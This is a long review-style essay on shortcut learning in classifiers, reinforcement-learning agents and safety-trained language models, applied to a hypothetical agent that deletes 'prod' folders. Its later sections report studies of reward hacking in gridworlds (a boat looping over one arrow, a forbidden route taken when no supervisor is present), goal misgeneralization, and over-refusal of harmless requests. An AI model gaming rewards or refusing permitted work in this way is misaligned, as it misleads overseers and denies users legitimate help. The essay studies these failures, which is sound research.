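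The comparison is uneven because the manipulations differed in strength. By the researchers' measurements, this kind of smoothing left about half of the texture, while the fine shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape. A network that depended on texture might still have performed well with the half that remained. The researchers acknowledge that their methods reduce features without eliminating them.

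Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found a different problem, which is that the usual scoring considers only a small set of categories. When they let networks give any ImageNet label, the networks named the shape in 4% of the conflict images and the texture in 21%, on average, so the well-known preference for texture describes only about a quarter of the answers. The preference is also scored as a ratio, so a network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80% and 20%. On a new set of pictures with clearer and better balanced cues, ResNet-50's preference for texture was 0.49, or essentially none, compared with 0.77 on the original set.

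The strong claim that these networks rely on texture and largely ignore shape therefore looks doubtful. But the fine shuffle hurt ResNet-50's performance much more than people's, so the older networks do seem to have relied unusually heavily on some kind of local detail, and perhaps the main mistake was calling it "texture".

Conflict tests and removal tests measure different things, and the difference matters for hazards. Suppose an agent is careful if it sees "prod" or finds no backup. A removal test that renames a "prod" folder with no backup would show no reliance on the word, because the agent would still find no backup and be careful. A conflict test would show the agent refusing to touch a "prod" folder that has a good backup. Both results would be correct, but a single ratio of cue-following to consequence-following answers would hide the fact that this agent has false alarms and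 no misses.

Weakening a cue also doesn't guarantee that the learner picks up the intended feature. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) tested networks on pairs of pictures made from the same 16 square patches, arranged to show, for instance, a wolf in one and an elephant in the other. A network gets credit only if it recognises both, which it cannot do from the patches alone. Training on stylized pictures made networks choose shape much more often on the older test that pits shape against texture, but had little or no effect on their anagram scores. An agent that has learned to disregard the word "prod" might likewise be no better at working out what can be recovered.

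### Getting the answer from half the question

The second line of work is on natural language inference, in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first (the premise) makes the second (the hypothesis) certainly true, possibly true, or false. To build a large data set called SNLI, crowd workers read photo captions, which served as premises, and wrote one hypothesis of each kind for each caption. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It got 67.0% right, against 34.3% for always choosing the most common label, even though the correct label depends on the premise. On MultiNLI, a later data set with more varied text, it got about 53%, against 35%.

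The workers' habits had revealed the answers. To write something false, they often used "nobody" or "no", or said that somebody was "sleeping", which contradicts almost any activity. "Cat" was also a sign of a false hypothesis, probably because so many of the photographs showed dogs. True hypotheses tended to be short and general, with words like "animal" and "outdoors", which both appeared in the example in the workers' instructions. "Tall" and "sad" were signs of the undecided category, because adding an unsupported detail is an easy way to write something that may or may not be true.

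None of these words was common. "Sleeping" appeared in 3.2% of the false hypotheses and "no" in 1.2%, so the classifier's score came from many weak cues combined. Someone searching the data for one suspicious keyword could easily have missed the problem.

Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran a similar check on ten data sets. Their model, which read only the hypothesis, scored 69.0% on SNLI and did better than always guessing the most common label on six of the ten sets. On one of them it scored 86.6%, higher than the best published result for a system that read both sentences. On the other four it did no better than guessing the most common label, so such cues are not inevitable. The largest gains came on the two sets for which people had been asked to write the hypotheses. Researchers still train hypothesis-only models,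 as in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026), which uses one to reduce a larger model's reliance on the same cues.

These tests don't show whether a model that reads both sentences uses the giveaways. To check, Gururangan and colleagues divided the SNLI test items into those their hypothesis-only classifier got right and those it got wrong. The best of three full models scored 93.4% on the first group and 72.7% on the second. We would expect this gap if the model used the giveaways, although the second group may also be harder for other reasons.

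To apply the method to hazards, a tester would remove whatever makes the action dangerous, such as the backup listing and the contents of the files, and train a classifier to predict the hazard label from the request and the path. On the 1,000 invented tasks, the classifier would score 100%, against 70% for always answering "safe". A high score doesn't always mean the tasks are flawed, since some commands are dangerous on nearly any machine. Accuracy can also miss a correlation. In the 100 workplace tasks, "prod" raises the chance of a hazard from 20% to 40%, but "safe" is still the best guess either way, so the classifier would score 70% with or without the word. The tester should therefore look at the predicted probabilities as well as the accuracy.

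Removing the giveaway items may create a new problem. Gururangan and colleagues observe that deleting all the false hypotheses containing "no" would leave the word mostly in the other two categories, making it evidence against "false". They suggest balancing such words across the labels instead. The same problem could be dangerous with hazards. If a developer dropped the 20 hazards marked "prod" from the 100 workplace tasks, every remaining task with that word would be safe, and an agent could learn to be less cautious when it sees the word.

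### Cases in which the heuristic always fails

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, guessed that models had learned to answer "true" whenever every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise, regardless of word order. In MultiNLI, such hypotheses are usually true. A model using this rule would correctly accept that "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge", but it would also wrongly accept that "The actor was paid by the judge" implies the same thing.

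The researchers built a test set called HANS with 30,000 sentence pairs from 30 templates. In every pair, all the words in the hypothesis also appear in the premise, but in exactly half the pairs the hypothesis does not follow. They trained four models on MultiNLI, including BERT, which answered 84% of ordinary test items correctly. On HANS, the models were nearly always right when the hypothesis followed. When it didn't, they mostly scored below 10%, though guessing would have scored 50%.

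A model that was merely confused by the sentences would be right about half the time, so confusion alone doesn't explain scores this far below chance. People found the test fairly hard too (crowd workers got 76% right and linguists 97%), but the crowd workers' errors were spread almost evenly between the two answers. BERT also seems to have been able to distinguish subjects from objects, since other work had found that it was good at matching verbs to their subjects, which requires that distinction. Yet it scored 0% on pairs in which the subject and object swapped places, such as "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor".

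McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 training examples that supported the overlap rule and 261 (about 11% of the total) that contradicted it. But 133 of the 261 had a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, so a model could handle those by learning one more keyword, much as the agent in the earlier calculation could add "live" to its warning words.

When the researchers added 30,000 HANS-like examples to the training data, an increase of about 8%, most of the models did very well on HANS. The researchers then left some types of example out of the additions to test whether the models would generalize to them. The models did for some types, but BERT scored 0% on passive sentences whose hypothesis did follow. The additions still contained many passives whose hypothesis did not follow, so BERT had probably replaced its old shortcut with a new one that linked passives to that answer.

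A test set like HANS for destructive actions would consist of cases in which the usual warning signs lead to the wrong answer. In one task, an ordinary copy command could overwrite the only copy of a file in a folder with a harmless name. In another, rm -rf could run on a "prod" path but delete only a cache that the system rebuilds every night. As in HANS, the set would also need matching cases in which the signs are right, because otherwise an agent could pass by doing the opposite of what they suggest.

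### Larger models and models trained with captions

The older results come from networks trained on much less data than current models. *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers* (Jaini, Clark and Geirhos, 2023) compared a range of classifiers on the original cue-conflict images.

| Classifier | Share of shape choices |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet | 21% |
| ViT-L, trained on a larger version of ImageNet | 42% |
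| CLIP, trained to match pictures with captions, using 80 prompts | 57% |
| The same CLIP model, using one prompt | 80% |
| ViT-22B, trained on 4 billion images | 87% |
| Imagen, an image generator used as a classifier | 99% |
| People | 96% |

The share of shape choices generally rises with the amount of training data, but the two figures for CLIP suggest that it is not a fixed property of a model. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (Wolff, Klein and colleagues, 2026) found that blurring alone could account for Imagen's score, which Jaini and colleagues had thought might come from the way such generators work. Imagen first shrinks each picture to 64 by 64 pixels, which removes fine texture. Blurring the pictures for a CLIP model steadily raised its share of shape choices from 60%. Similarly, an agent that never saw file paths would pass a test for over-reliance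 on "prod".

The newer models also did better on other measures. In the shuffling and smoothing experiments, CLIP came closest to people, keeping 76% of its accuracy after the fine shuffle. In the anagram test, SigLIP, which is also trained with captions, recognised both pictures in 78% of pairs. A network of the same design trained only on labels did so in 24%, although the two were about equally accurate on ImageNet. DINOv2, which learns from pictures without captions or labels, was also among the best, so language may not be the reason for the improvement. The newer models differ from the older ones in the amount and variety of their data and in what they learn to predict, and the comparisons don't separate the effects of these differences.

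Agents usually run on models that combine language with other inputs. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) tested such models, using chat models that can read images. When asked to pick the category, the models chose the shape between 53% and 74% of the time, more than older image networks but well below people. Rewording the prompt could move the share between 49% and 72% with little effect on accuracy.

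A closer parallel to "prod" is a written label that contradicts the thing it is attached to. In *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), seven models saw a simple drawing of a cat with the word "DOG" across it and had to name the animal. Six answered "Dog" in all 50 attempts. However, this test used a single sparse drawing, and swapping some of the labels on pictures of fruit had a much smaller effect. *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026) found that models often favoured images over text when the two conflicted with what the models had learned in training, and that this preference varied with the order of the inputs, the data set and the model family.

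The strength of the visual evidence also seems to matter. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) recoloured familiar objects, such as turning a banana purple, and asked six models what colour they were. With clear pictures, the models reported the colour shown 64% to 79% of the time. As the colour in the pictures was reduced, five of the six more often gave the object's usual colour instead.

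### A prediction for agents

An agent built on a recent model is unlikely to rely purely on a cue, as BERT seems to have relied on word overlap. The image results suggest that broad pretraining makes models use the intended feature more. But BERT was also pretrained and had relevant knowledge of grammar, and it still used the word-overlap heuristic after further training on a narrow data set. Training an agent on a few hundred similar hazards is more like that experiment than like training CLIP on a huge collection of captioned pictures. BERT is tiny by current standards, so its result is a reason for concern but little reason to expect near-zero scores from a recent model.

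The most plausible outcome is that the agent takes some care with unmarked hazards but more with equally serious marked ones. The gap should be smaller when the evidence of danger is already on the screen than when the agent would have to run another command to find it. The gap will probably also vary with the wording of the instructions, so a tester would need to try several wordings before attributing a result to the model. If an agent trained only on marked hazards took equal care with unmarked ones, even when it had to look for the evidence, that would count strongly against the prediction.

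## Experiments on reinforcement-learning agents

A reinforcement-learning agent learns from the results of its own actions, whereas a classifier learns from a fixed set of labeled examples. If the agent deletes a folder, it finds out what happens, but not what would have happened if it had asked first. Its actions also determine which situations it meets next. This could help against shortcuts, because an agent with a bad rule may run into cases where the rule fails, but it could also make them more persistent, because an agent that avoids something stops learning about it.

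### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a video game in which a figure starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. OpenAI built it to measure how well agents cope with levels they have never seen, and a program generates the levels so agents can train on a very large number of them. OpenAI's *Quantifying generalization in reinforcement learning* explains that the coin lies at the end of each level. An agent can therefore learn the shortcut of going to the end instead of getting the coin, and it will earn the same reward however many levels the program generates.

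Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, showed that agents can learn a shortcut instead of the intended goal. They trained agents for 200 million time steps on 100,000 levels with a coin at the end of each, giving a reward of 10 for the coin and nothing for anything else. They then moved the coin to random reachable places. The agents still dodged the obstacles skilfully, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They had probably learned to recognise obstacles anywhere because the layout of the obstacles varied throughout training.

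*CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment and tested the trained agent on 50,000 levels with moved coins. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of them, but a policy that moved and jumped to the right at random got it in 55.50%, because the coin is often on the way. The trained agent's small advantage could come entirely from being better at staying alive, and the researchers found it jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin visible behind it. Tests of destructive actions need the same kind of baseline, since even an agent that never takes care does no harm in most tasks.

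Langosco and colleagues also varied how many training levels had a randomly placed coin. When 2% of levels did, agents ran past the coin roughly two-thirds less often, and more variation helped further. This is encouraging, but 2% of 100,000 levels is 2,000 levels, while 2% of the 1,000 terminal tasks would be only 20. In the earlier crossover calculation, the number of exceptions mattered more than their share.

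The kind of variation matters too. In a second game, a mouse had to find cheese in a maze, and the cheese was always in the top right corner during training. When the researchers moved it, the mouse still went to the corner. They then trained agents with the cheese placed randomly in a small region around the corner, which they enlarged in steps. The agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large. A developer who varied the label by using "prod-db", "prod2" and "production" would be making a similarly small change, since the agent could still rely on the name in all three cases.

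In a third game, the agents learned to pursue a useful step as if it were the goal. They earned a reward for each chest they opened, and each chest took one key. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training, so picking up every key was a good strategy. When keys outnumbered chests, the agents made detours to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were useless. An agent trained to make backups before deleting anything might likewise make backups that are unnecessary or impossible to restore.

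It can be difficult to find out what such an agent has learned, even with access to its internals. The CoinRun agents had two parts, an "actor" that chose the moves and a "critic" that estimated future reward. The critic gave high estimates near the end of the level, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. But when the researchers made the end wall permeable, the actor went straight through it all 114 times it got there. It had learned to go right, even when that took it away from the wall, which the critic had learned to value most highly.

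### Skilful failures

Langosco and colleagues call this kind of failure goal misgeneralization. It occurs when an agent in a new environment earns little of the intended reward because it continues to act capably but appears to pursue something else. To make "appears to pursue" precise, they compare two explanations of the agent's path *τ* through the environment. One is that the path came from something pursuing one of a set of possible goals *R*. Its probability is

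*p*<sub>agent</sub>(*τ*) = Σ<sub>*R*</sub> *p*(*τ* | *R*) × *η*(*R*)

where *η*(*R*) is how likely each goal was beforehand. The other explanation is that the path came from a "device", a fixed table of reactions with no goal behind it. An agent misgeneralizes its goal if its reward is low and the first explanation gives its paths the higher probability.

The researchers tested the definition on a 20-by-20 grid. For a path that led efficiently to the goal's old position, the negative log probability was 14.1 under the goal explanation and 30 under the device explanation (lower means more probable). For a path that mostly wandered at random, the figures were 72 and 69, so the device explanation fit slightly better. The researchers had constructed these paths to represent the two kinds of failure, so the test shows that the definition can distinguish clear cases. The calculation quickly becomes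 impractical in larger environments, and it would be hard to list all the goals a software agent might have.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022; a different team from the one that studied simplicity bias) uses a broader definition that applies to any learning system. It adds the condition that the model is capable of the intended task in the new setting, meaning that a little more training or a better prompt would get it to do the task well. An agent that deletes an unmarked database would meet this condition if it could easily be taught to check for a backup. Neither definition requires the model to want anything or to represent a goal internally.

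Shortcuts have much the same cause in agents as in classifiers, but where a classifier would give a wrong label, an agent can carry out a long series of competent steps based on its mistake. If it mistakes an irreplaceable database for scratch data, it may find the right password, clear a lock that would have stopped a less capable agent, and retry the deletion until it works.

CoinRun is still an imperfect model of the terminal tasks, because it concerns what an agent seeks, whereas the cue rule concerns when an agent holds back. Shah and colleagues describe a closer case, in which an agent gained a point for each apple it collected and lost a point whenever one of the monsters chasing it caught it. Each shield it picked up destroyed one monster. They trained one agent on episodes of 25 steps, during which monsters were almost always present, and tested it on episodes of 200 steps. After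 the first 25 steps, the agent had often destroyed all the monsters, but it kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Agents trained on episodes of 100 or 200 steps had experienced periods without monsters, and afterwards they picked up shields no more often than an agent moving at random.

This is a false alarm, and it arose because training lacked safe situations. The agent had never received a point for a shield, so its experience contained the information it needed, but constant precautions had lowered its score very little in the short episodes. It collected shields somewhat less once the monsters were gone, so its rule lay somewhere between "always collect shields" and "collect shields when there are monsters".

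Language models can pick up unnecessary precautions from a handful of examples. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, ten sample dialogues that each required asking for two unknown numbers before working out a sum. When they gave it 6 + 2 to evaluate, Gopher responded with "What's 6?", although the prompt included an instruction to give the answer once all the values were known. An agent could easily develop the same habit of asking unnecessary questions if every hazard in its training ended with a question to the user.

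Evidence of failure also may not help an agent that has had no reason to use it. In another of their examples, an agent learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. The researchers then replaced the expert with a bot that always visited them in a wrong order. The agent could observe its own past reward, but it kept following the bot and losing points at one sphere after another, because following had always worked during training. A terminal agent that can see an empty list of backups might ignore it for the same reason.

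### Correlations that acting can break

In one well-known kind of confusion, the careful behaviour itself produces the misleading cue. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a network that learns to drive by copying a human driver from camera images. The images include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network learns to brake when the light is on. This predicts the driver's actions well, because a driver who is braking in one frame is usually still braking in the next, but on the road the network never starts to brake. A second network, trained on images without the dashboard, has to rely on pedestrians as the cue instead, and drives well. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) attributes the correlation between the light and braking to a common cause, the hazard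 on the road, which makes the driver brake and thereby turns on the light.

De Haan and colleagues ran experiments with the same structure as the brake-light illustration. In three Atari games they printed a symbol for the player's previous action on the screen, and in two control tasks they added the previous action to the inputs. With or without this extra information, the networks predicted the expert's choices almost perfectly on demonstrations held out from training. When the networks had to act themselves, those that could see the previous action either needed many more demonstrations to match the others or never matched them. In Pong, the extra information improved a network's predictions of the expert but made it play worse.

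They also reproduce results from a driving experiment in the video game GTA V, in which nobody had planted a cue. A network given the car's recent path predicted the expert's driving better than one without it, but averaged 6.49 collisions, compared with 3.38 for the other. The researchers attribute this to the same confusion, although the experiment was not designed to test for it.

Developers often train agents to imitate records of good work. A model could mistake a result of caution in these records for a reason to be careful, much as a driving model could mistake the brake light on the dashboard for a reason to brake. Suppose an engineer who notices irreplaceable data starts with a dry run, which lists what a command would delete without deleting it, and then proceeds carefully. A model trained on many such records might learn to be careful only once a dry run is on the screen, in which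 case it would never start one when working alone.

Letting the learner act can solve this problem. De Haan and colleagues trained a single network that could work with any subset of its inputs, had it act using different subsets, and used the total reward from each episode to work out which inputs to keep. A driver that waits for the brake light before braking, for example, soon crashes and earns less reward. In the two control tasks, a few dozen episodes were enough to identify the inputs that guided the expert.

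The driver's own braking turns on the brake light, so driving differently breaks the link between the light and the hazard. But the terminal agent's actions don't affect which folders have "prod" in their names. If every folder with "prod" in its name is dangerous in training, the link between the name and the danger holds whatever the agent tries. Acting for 200 million steps did not help the CoinRun agents, because the coin was always at the end of the level. Acting helps against a cue that the agent's own behaviour produces, but it helps against other cues only if the training environment contains exceptions for the agent to find.

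### Lava in unfamiliar grids

An early experiment in *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning* (Kenton, Filos and colleagues, 2019) studied how agents can avoid disasters in new places. The agents moved around a five-by-five grid with one goal and one square of lava. Reaching the goal earned a point, stepping on the lava lost a point, and either one ended the episode. Running out of time after 50 steps counted as an acceptable failure, and stepping on the lava as a catastrophe. In the harder version, the agents could at first see only the squares around them.

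The standard agent was a deep Q-network, which estimates the future reward from each possible action and takes the action with the highest estimate. The researchers trained agents on varying numbers of grids until their performance stopped improving, then tested them on new grids. Even after training on 1,000 grids, the standard agent stepped on lava in some of the new ones. When it failed to reach the goal, it often ended up in the lava instead of safely running out of time.

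This failure is closer to overfitting, and is not a shortcut in the sense used so far. The new grids came from the same source as the training grids, and lava was always red, so the cue was perfectly reliable. Kenton and colleagues cite earlier work in which 10,000 similar grids were enough for perfect generalisation. The agent's design probably contributed too. It received the picture as one long list of pixel values, with nothing built in to treat a red square in one corner like a red square in another. A language model, by contrast, processes "prod" much the same way wherever it appears in a path. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about cue rules, but it shows that an agent can perform perfectly in training and still run into a familiar, clearly marked danger in an unfamiliar arrangement.

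Two modifications reduced the number of catastrophes. The first was to average the estimates of nine separately trained networks. In one of the researchers' examples, a single network would have moved the agent into the lava, but the average of the nine kept it out. The second was a "blocker", a classifier trained on the agent's own record of catastrophes. If the blocker rated an action as too dangerous, the agent tried its next choice instead. When trained on more than 100 grids, however, the agent solved fewer new grids with the blocker than without it. The researchers suggest that the blocker also rejected safe moves.

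Neither method would do much about the word "prod". Averaging works when the networks make different mistakes, but nine networks trained on the same 1,000 tasks could all learn the cue rule and agree that an unmarked database was safe to delete. A blocker trained on the same record would have the same gap. (If the nine happened to learn different rules, their disagreement would be a useful warning, which is a reason to try to make them differ.)

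The results were also weaker in a simplified CoinRun with lava as the only obstacle. The researchers trained agents on 10, 25, 50 or 200 levels, and combining five agents did not significantly reduce falls into the lava. They suspect this is because an agent in CoinRun landed in the lava several steps after it jumped, with no way to turn back in mid-air, whereas in the grid the disaster came one step after the mistake. The combined agents' estimates did help to predict a fall, which could allow an agent to call for human help. Taking the agents' disagreement into account improved the prediction when the fall was one step away and the agents had trained on ten levels, but helped less with falls ten steps away or with more training levels. Some destructive actions have a similar delay. If an agent shortens the time a company keeps its backups, the loss appears only when somebody needs an old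 file.

### The hot stove effect

An agent that wrongly treats a folder as safe deletes it, and the bad result gives the agent a reason to change. An agent that wrongly treats a folder as dangerous leaves it alone, so it gets no evidence of its mistake. The organisation theorists Jerker Denrell and James March named this the hot stove effect in 2001, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that sits on a hot stove lid will never sit on one again, even when it is cold.

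Suppose that 10% of the folders marked "prod" hold irreplaceable data, and that an agent learning on the job stops deleting anything in marked folders after its first loss. About half of these agents would have stopped by their seventh marked task, and 99.5% by their fiftieth, although 90% of marked folders are harmless. An agent that adjusted its estimates gradually would take longer to stop. It would still correct an estimate of the risk that was too low, because it would keep deleting and see the losses, but an estimate that was too high could persist, because the agent would stop deleting and get no more evidence.

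Stopping may well be the right choice for an agent that can see only the word, since a 10% chance of destroying a database is too great a risk for a routine job. But an agent that stops has no chance to learn the consequence rule, which would let it delete the harmless 90%. This problem is more serious when the agent simply refuses, because it then learns nothing about the folder. Asking the user or listing the backups often shows whether the folder is safe to delete, without the risk of deleting it. Developers who want false alarms to become rarer with experience should therefore reward checking over refusing.

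In a simulation, the developer can restore the machine after every episode, so destructive mistakes do no lasting damage and the agent can try marked folders thousands of times. Resets reduce false alarms only if the agent does try marked folders and some of them are harmless. Some methods ensure that the agent tries them by forcing random actions. The deep Q-networks above, for example, chose at random at least 5% of the time during training. The 1,000 terminal tasks contain no harmless marked folders, so the agent would have the same false alarms even with unlimited resets.

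An agent that learns without resets can do permanent damage before it learns to avoid it. Shah and colleagues trained an agent that earned points by chopping down trees, in a world where trees grew back faster when more of them were standing. At first the agent was so bad at chopping that getting better always increased its reward. Once it became good at chopping, it cleared nearly all the trees, then earned almost no reward for a long time before it learned to leave some standing. When the researchers set the minimum regrowth rate to zero, the trees died out and the agent could never recover. Nothing in the agent's early experience distinguished chopping fast from chopping sustainably, and the difference came to matter because the agent became more competent.

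A compromise is to learn about danger in simulation and then act cautiously in the real setting. Zhang, Cheung and colleagues (2020) tested this approach in *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings*. Agents first practised in varied simulated environments where catastrophes did no lasting harm, and trained a group of models to predict the outcomes of their actions. In a new environment, one version of the method scored each plan using only the worse half of its predicted outcomes. As the agent gathered experience, its predictions became more certain and it acted less cautiously. In four tests, including driving a wider car and controlling a simulated robot with a disabled joint, agents using the method earned higher rewards with fewer catastrophes than those using the alternatives.

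This kind of caution comes from uncertainty, so it should fade where the agent learns from experience that an action is safe. It also depends on the models being uncertain about actions that might be dangerous. If every simulated hazard had carried the same mark, the models could confidently predict that an unmarked hazard was safe, and the agent would not be cautious.

### Language models that lock in early

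The agents described so far mostly learned from scratch, but a language model has already learned a great deal about danger before it takes its first action. Two 2026 papers tested language models on text versions of the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small environments published in 2017. In several of these environments, the agent observes a reward, and a hidden score measures whether it behaves as the designers intended.

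Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, used reinforcement learning to train four Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Their method has a model attempt each task several times (here, four) and reinforces the attempts that did better than the others in the group. This can make a habit hard to lose, because training can compare the habit with an alternative only when both appear in the same group. If a model tries the alternative 1% of the time, only about 4% of its groups will include it.

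The clearest case of lock-in is an island where the agent must reach a goal without stepping into water. The visible reward and the hidden score were the same. Reaching the goal and falling into the water both ended the episode, and the agent lost a point for each step. Models with up to 7 billion parameters misidentified water as the goal and learned to head for it, because drowning quickly lost fewer points than wandering. They never reached the goal often enough to learn that it scored far higher. The largest trained model reached it reliably in one training run, but not consistently across runs. Much larger models without training on the task nearly always solved it, so the failure depended on how well a model could interpret the grid before training.

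The other examples are weaker evidence about shortcuts. In one, a short route crossed a forbidden square, and the agent lost points for this only when a supervisor was present. The hidden score counted the violation either way. The models learned to take the short route, and even for the 14-billion-parameter model, the visible reward rose to about 40 while the hidden score reached only about 25. But the short route earned more when the supervisor was absent, so training rewarded the wrong behaviour. Langosco and colleagues distinguish this problem, a misspecified reward, from goal misgeneralization, which can happen even when the reward is correct.

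In the second example, a boat was supposed to complete laps but could earn points by moving back and forth over one arrow. The larger models learned to do this, earning a visible reward of about 22 and a hidden score near zero. Çağatan and Zhao attribute the result to a lack of exploration. But an untrained model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, completed laps in the same environment and earned a visible reward of only 24. The two strategies earned almost the same visible reward, much as the cue rule and the consequence rule do in the terminal tasks, so even a model that had tried both would have gained little by switching.

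The researchers tried giving credit for individual steps, prompting the models to explore, showing them more of their history and rewarding varied output. None of these prevented the failures. The exploration prompt delayed the switch to the short route, but models that found the route kept using it. In a fourth environment, where lava moves to a different place, training worked at all four model sizes, so reinforcement learning doesn't always make language models settle on a bad strategy.

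Çağatan and Zhao also found a model that looked safe because it had misread the task. In an environment that tests whether an agent will accept being switched off, Qwen3-235B-Thinking got about the highest possible hidden score without any training, a result that alone would have suggested the model respects human control. Its written reasoning showed that it mistook the switch-off square for an item to collect. It walked into the square and, after being shut down, concluded that it had picked up the item.

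### Rules learned from a one-bit warning

In *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, Gallego (2026) had models write down what they learned, so readers can see the rules directly instead of inferring them from behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash planned routes through five of the gridworlds. After each episode, they found out which steps had been dangerous, but not why, and wrote a short list of rules for the next round. The models' weights didn't change, so only the rules carried over.

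With this method, Claude's median number of warnings was zero in all five environments after three rounds of three episodes. Models that received no warnings and reflected on the visible reward often did badly, and in the boat race Claude went from completing laps properly to going round the wrong way. The method also worked fairly well despite false warnings. When half of all harmless steps set off a warning, the hidden score fell by 15% on average, though by 59% in the environment with the absent supervisor.

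Most of the rules name a cue, although Gallego describes them as correct reasoning about the hazards. One is "Never step on C cells", where C is the letter that marks the forbidden square. Another is to treat W cells as walls, with no mention that W stands for whisky, which makes most of the agent's later actions random. Cell B disables the mechanism that lets people interrupt the agent, which is why the designers wanted it left alone. It does the agent no harm, but a third rule describes it as a dangerous hazard. All three rules work perfectly as long as the letters keep their meanings.

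In one grid, the agent has to move a box, and pushing the box into a corner is irreversible. Claude's first rule was that entering the box's square from the north "pushes it into a dangerous position", while entering from the west pushes it safely to the right. This is close to the cause, but it leaves out what makes the position dangerous. The next version kept only the directions, with north as dangerous and west as safe. In a grid with the corner on the right, that rule would send the agent the wrong way. A rule based on the cause would be to avoid pushing a box anywhere it cannot be moved out of again.

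The models had little reason to write such a rule, because each grid kept the same layout from round to round, and naming a letter or a direction was enough to stop the warnings. The same is true of an office version of the task, in which the agent migrates a database. The action called "replace" overwrites the whole schema (the database's structure) in one step, which is faster but destroys data, and this action always carries the hidden penalty. Both models learned to avoid the penalty, but the rule "never use replace" would have been enough to do that.

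Gallego did not try the rules on rearranged or relabelled grids, which would be an easy way to test how much the models had learned beyond the original labels and layout. A tester could swap the letters B and I, move the corner to the other side of the box, or add a migration in which "replace" acts on a disposable copy and "alter" drops the only column of customer addresses. One advantage of written rules over rules hidden in a network's weights is that a person who reads "Never step on C cells" can see at once that it depends on a label, and can rewrite it before using the agent in another environment.

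## Experiments on language models trained to refuse harm

Developers have trained chat models to avoid harm for years, so researchers can test directly whether that training teaches cues. Developers usually fine-tune a model on harmful requests paired with refusals, or reward it for refusing. This often makes the model refuse harmless requests too, a false alarm known as over-refusal in work on chat models. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", a harmless question about stopping a computer program. A model that refuses it because of the word "kill" has learned something very similar to the cue rule.

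### Refusing the harmless part of a request

Most of the words in a harmful request are harmless. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested whether training also teaches a model to refuse in response to those words. They had GPT-4o remove only the harmful part of each training request. For example, a request for steps to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became one for steps to open a filing cabinet and retrieve documents legally. They then fine-tuned an "uncensored" version of Llama 3, which rarely refuses anything.

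Before this training, the model refused 3.6% of the cleaned-up requests. After training on refusals alone, it refused all of them, as expected, because the training contained no other kind of answer. A more informative experiment added ordinary helpful answers to the training, with four times the weight of the refusals, and the model still refused 71.4%. When the researchers reworded the cleaned-up requests to be less like the originals, refusals fell to 45.4%. The model was therefore refusing these harmless requests partly because they resembled the ones in its training.

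The model also refused some requests that contained no alarming cues. When the helpful answers in its training data came from a general collection of about 22,000 instructions, it refused 96% of a set of school maths problems. When they instead answered 248 harmless requests modelled on the cleaned-up ones, it refused 1%. As in the earlier calculation about exceptions to the "prod" pattern, a few relevant examples helped more than thousands of ordinary ones.

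### Two shortcuts in one training run

In *DeShortcut-Align*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tracked shortcuts in reasoning models over the course of training. The models had 1.7 to 14 billion parameters and wrote out their reasoning before answering. The researchers distinguished the user's intent, which should decide whether the model refuses, from two kinds of surface feature. Lexical shortcuts rely on sensitive words such as "exploit", while formatting shortcuts rely on the template around the request, including markers for whose turn it is and a standard instruction to reason first.

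The researchers tested for the formatting shortcut by removing the template and leaving the request unchanged. After ordinary fine-tuning on safe answers, a 7-billion-parameter model resisted 99.0% of one set of harmful requests with the template and 77.7% without it. Across three sets, the average gap was 12.8 percentage points, up from 1.2 before the safety training. But another model, Qwen3-4B, had a gap of 13.8 points before this training, so the training cannot have caused all of the dependence on the template. An agent that always trains in the same terminal program, under the same instructions, could likewise become careful only in that setting.

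Liu and colleagues observed three phases during reinforcement learning. In the first 40 steps, the reward rose quickly, along with false alarms and the template gap. From step 40 to step 100, the gap narrowed but false alarms kept rising, which the researchers interpret as a shift from the template to sensitive words. After step 100, the reward levelled off near its maximum and provided very little learning signal.

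They compare this last phase to gradient starvation, and the arithmetic of their training method, GRPO, makes the comparison fairly exact. Like the method in Çağatan and Zhao's gridworld experiments, GRPO compares a group of four answers to the same prompt. An answer *i* with reward *r*<sub>*i*</sub> gets an advantage,

*A*<sub>*i*</sub> = (*r*<sub>*i*</sub> − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group + *ε*)

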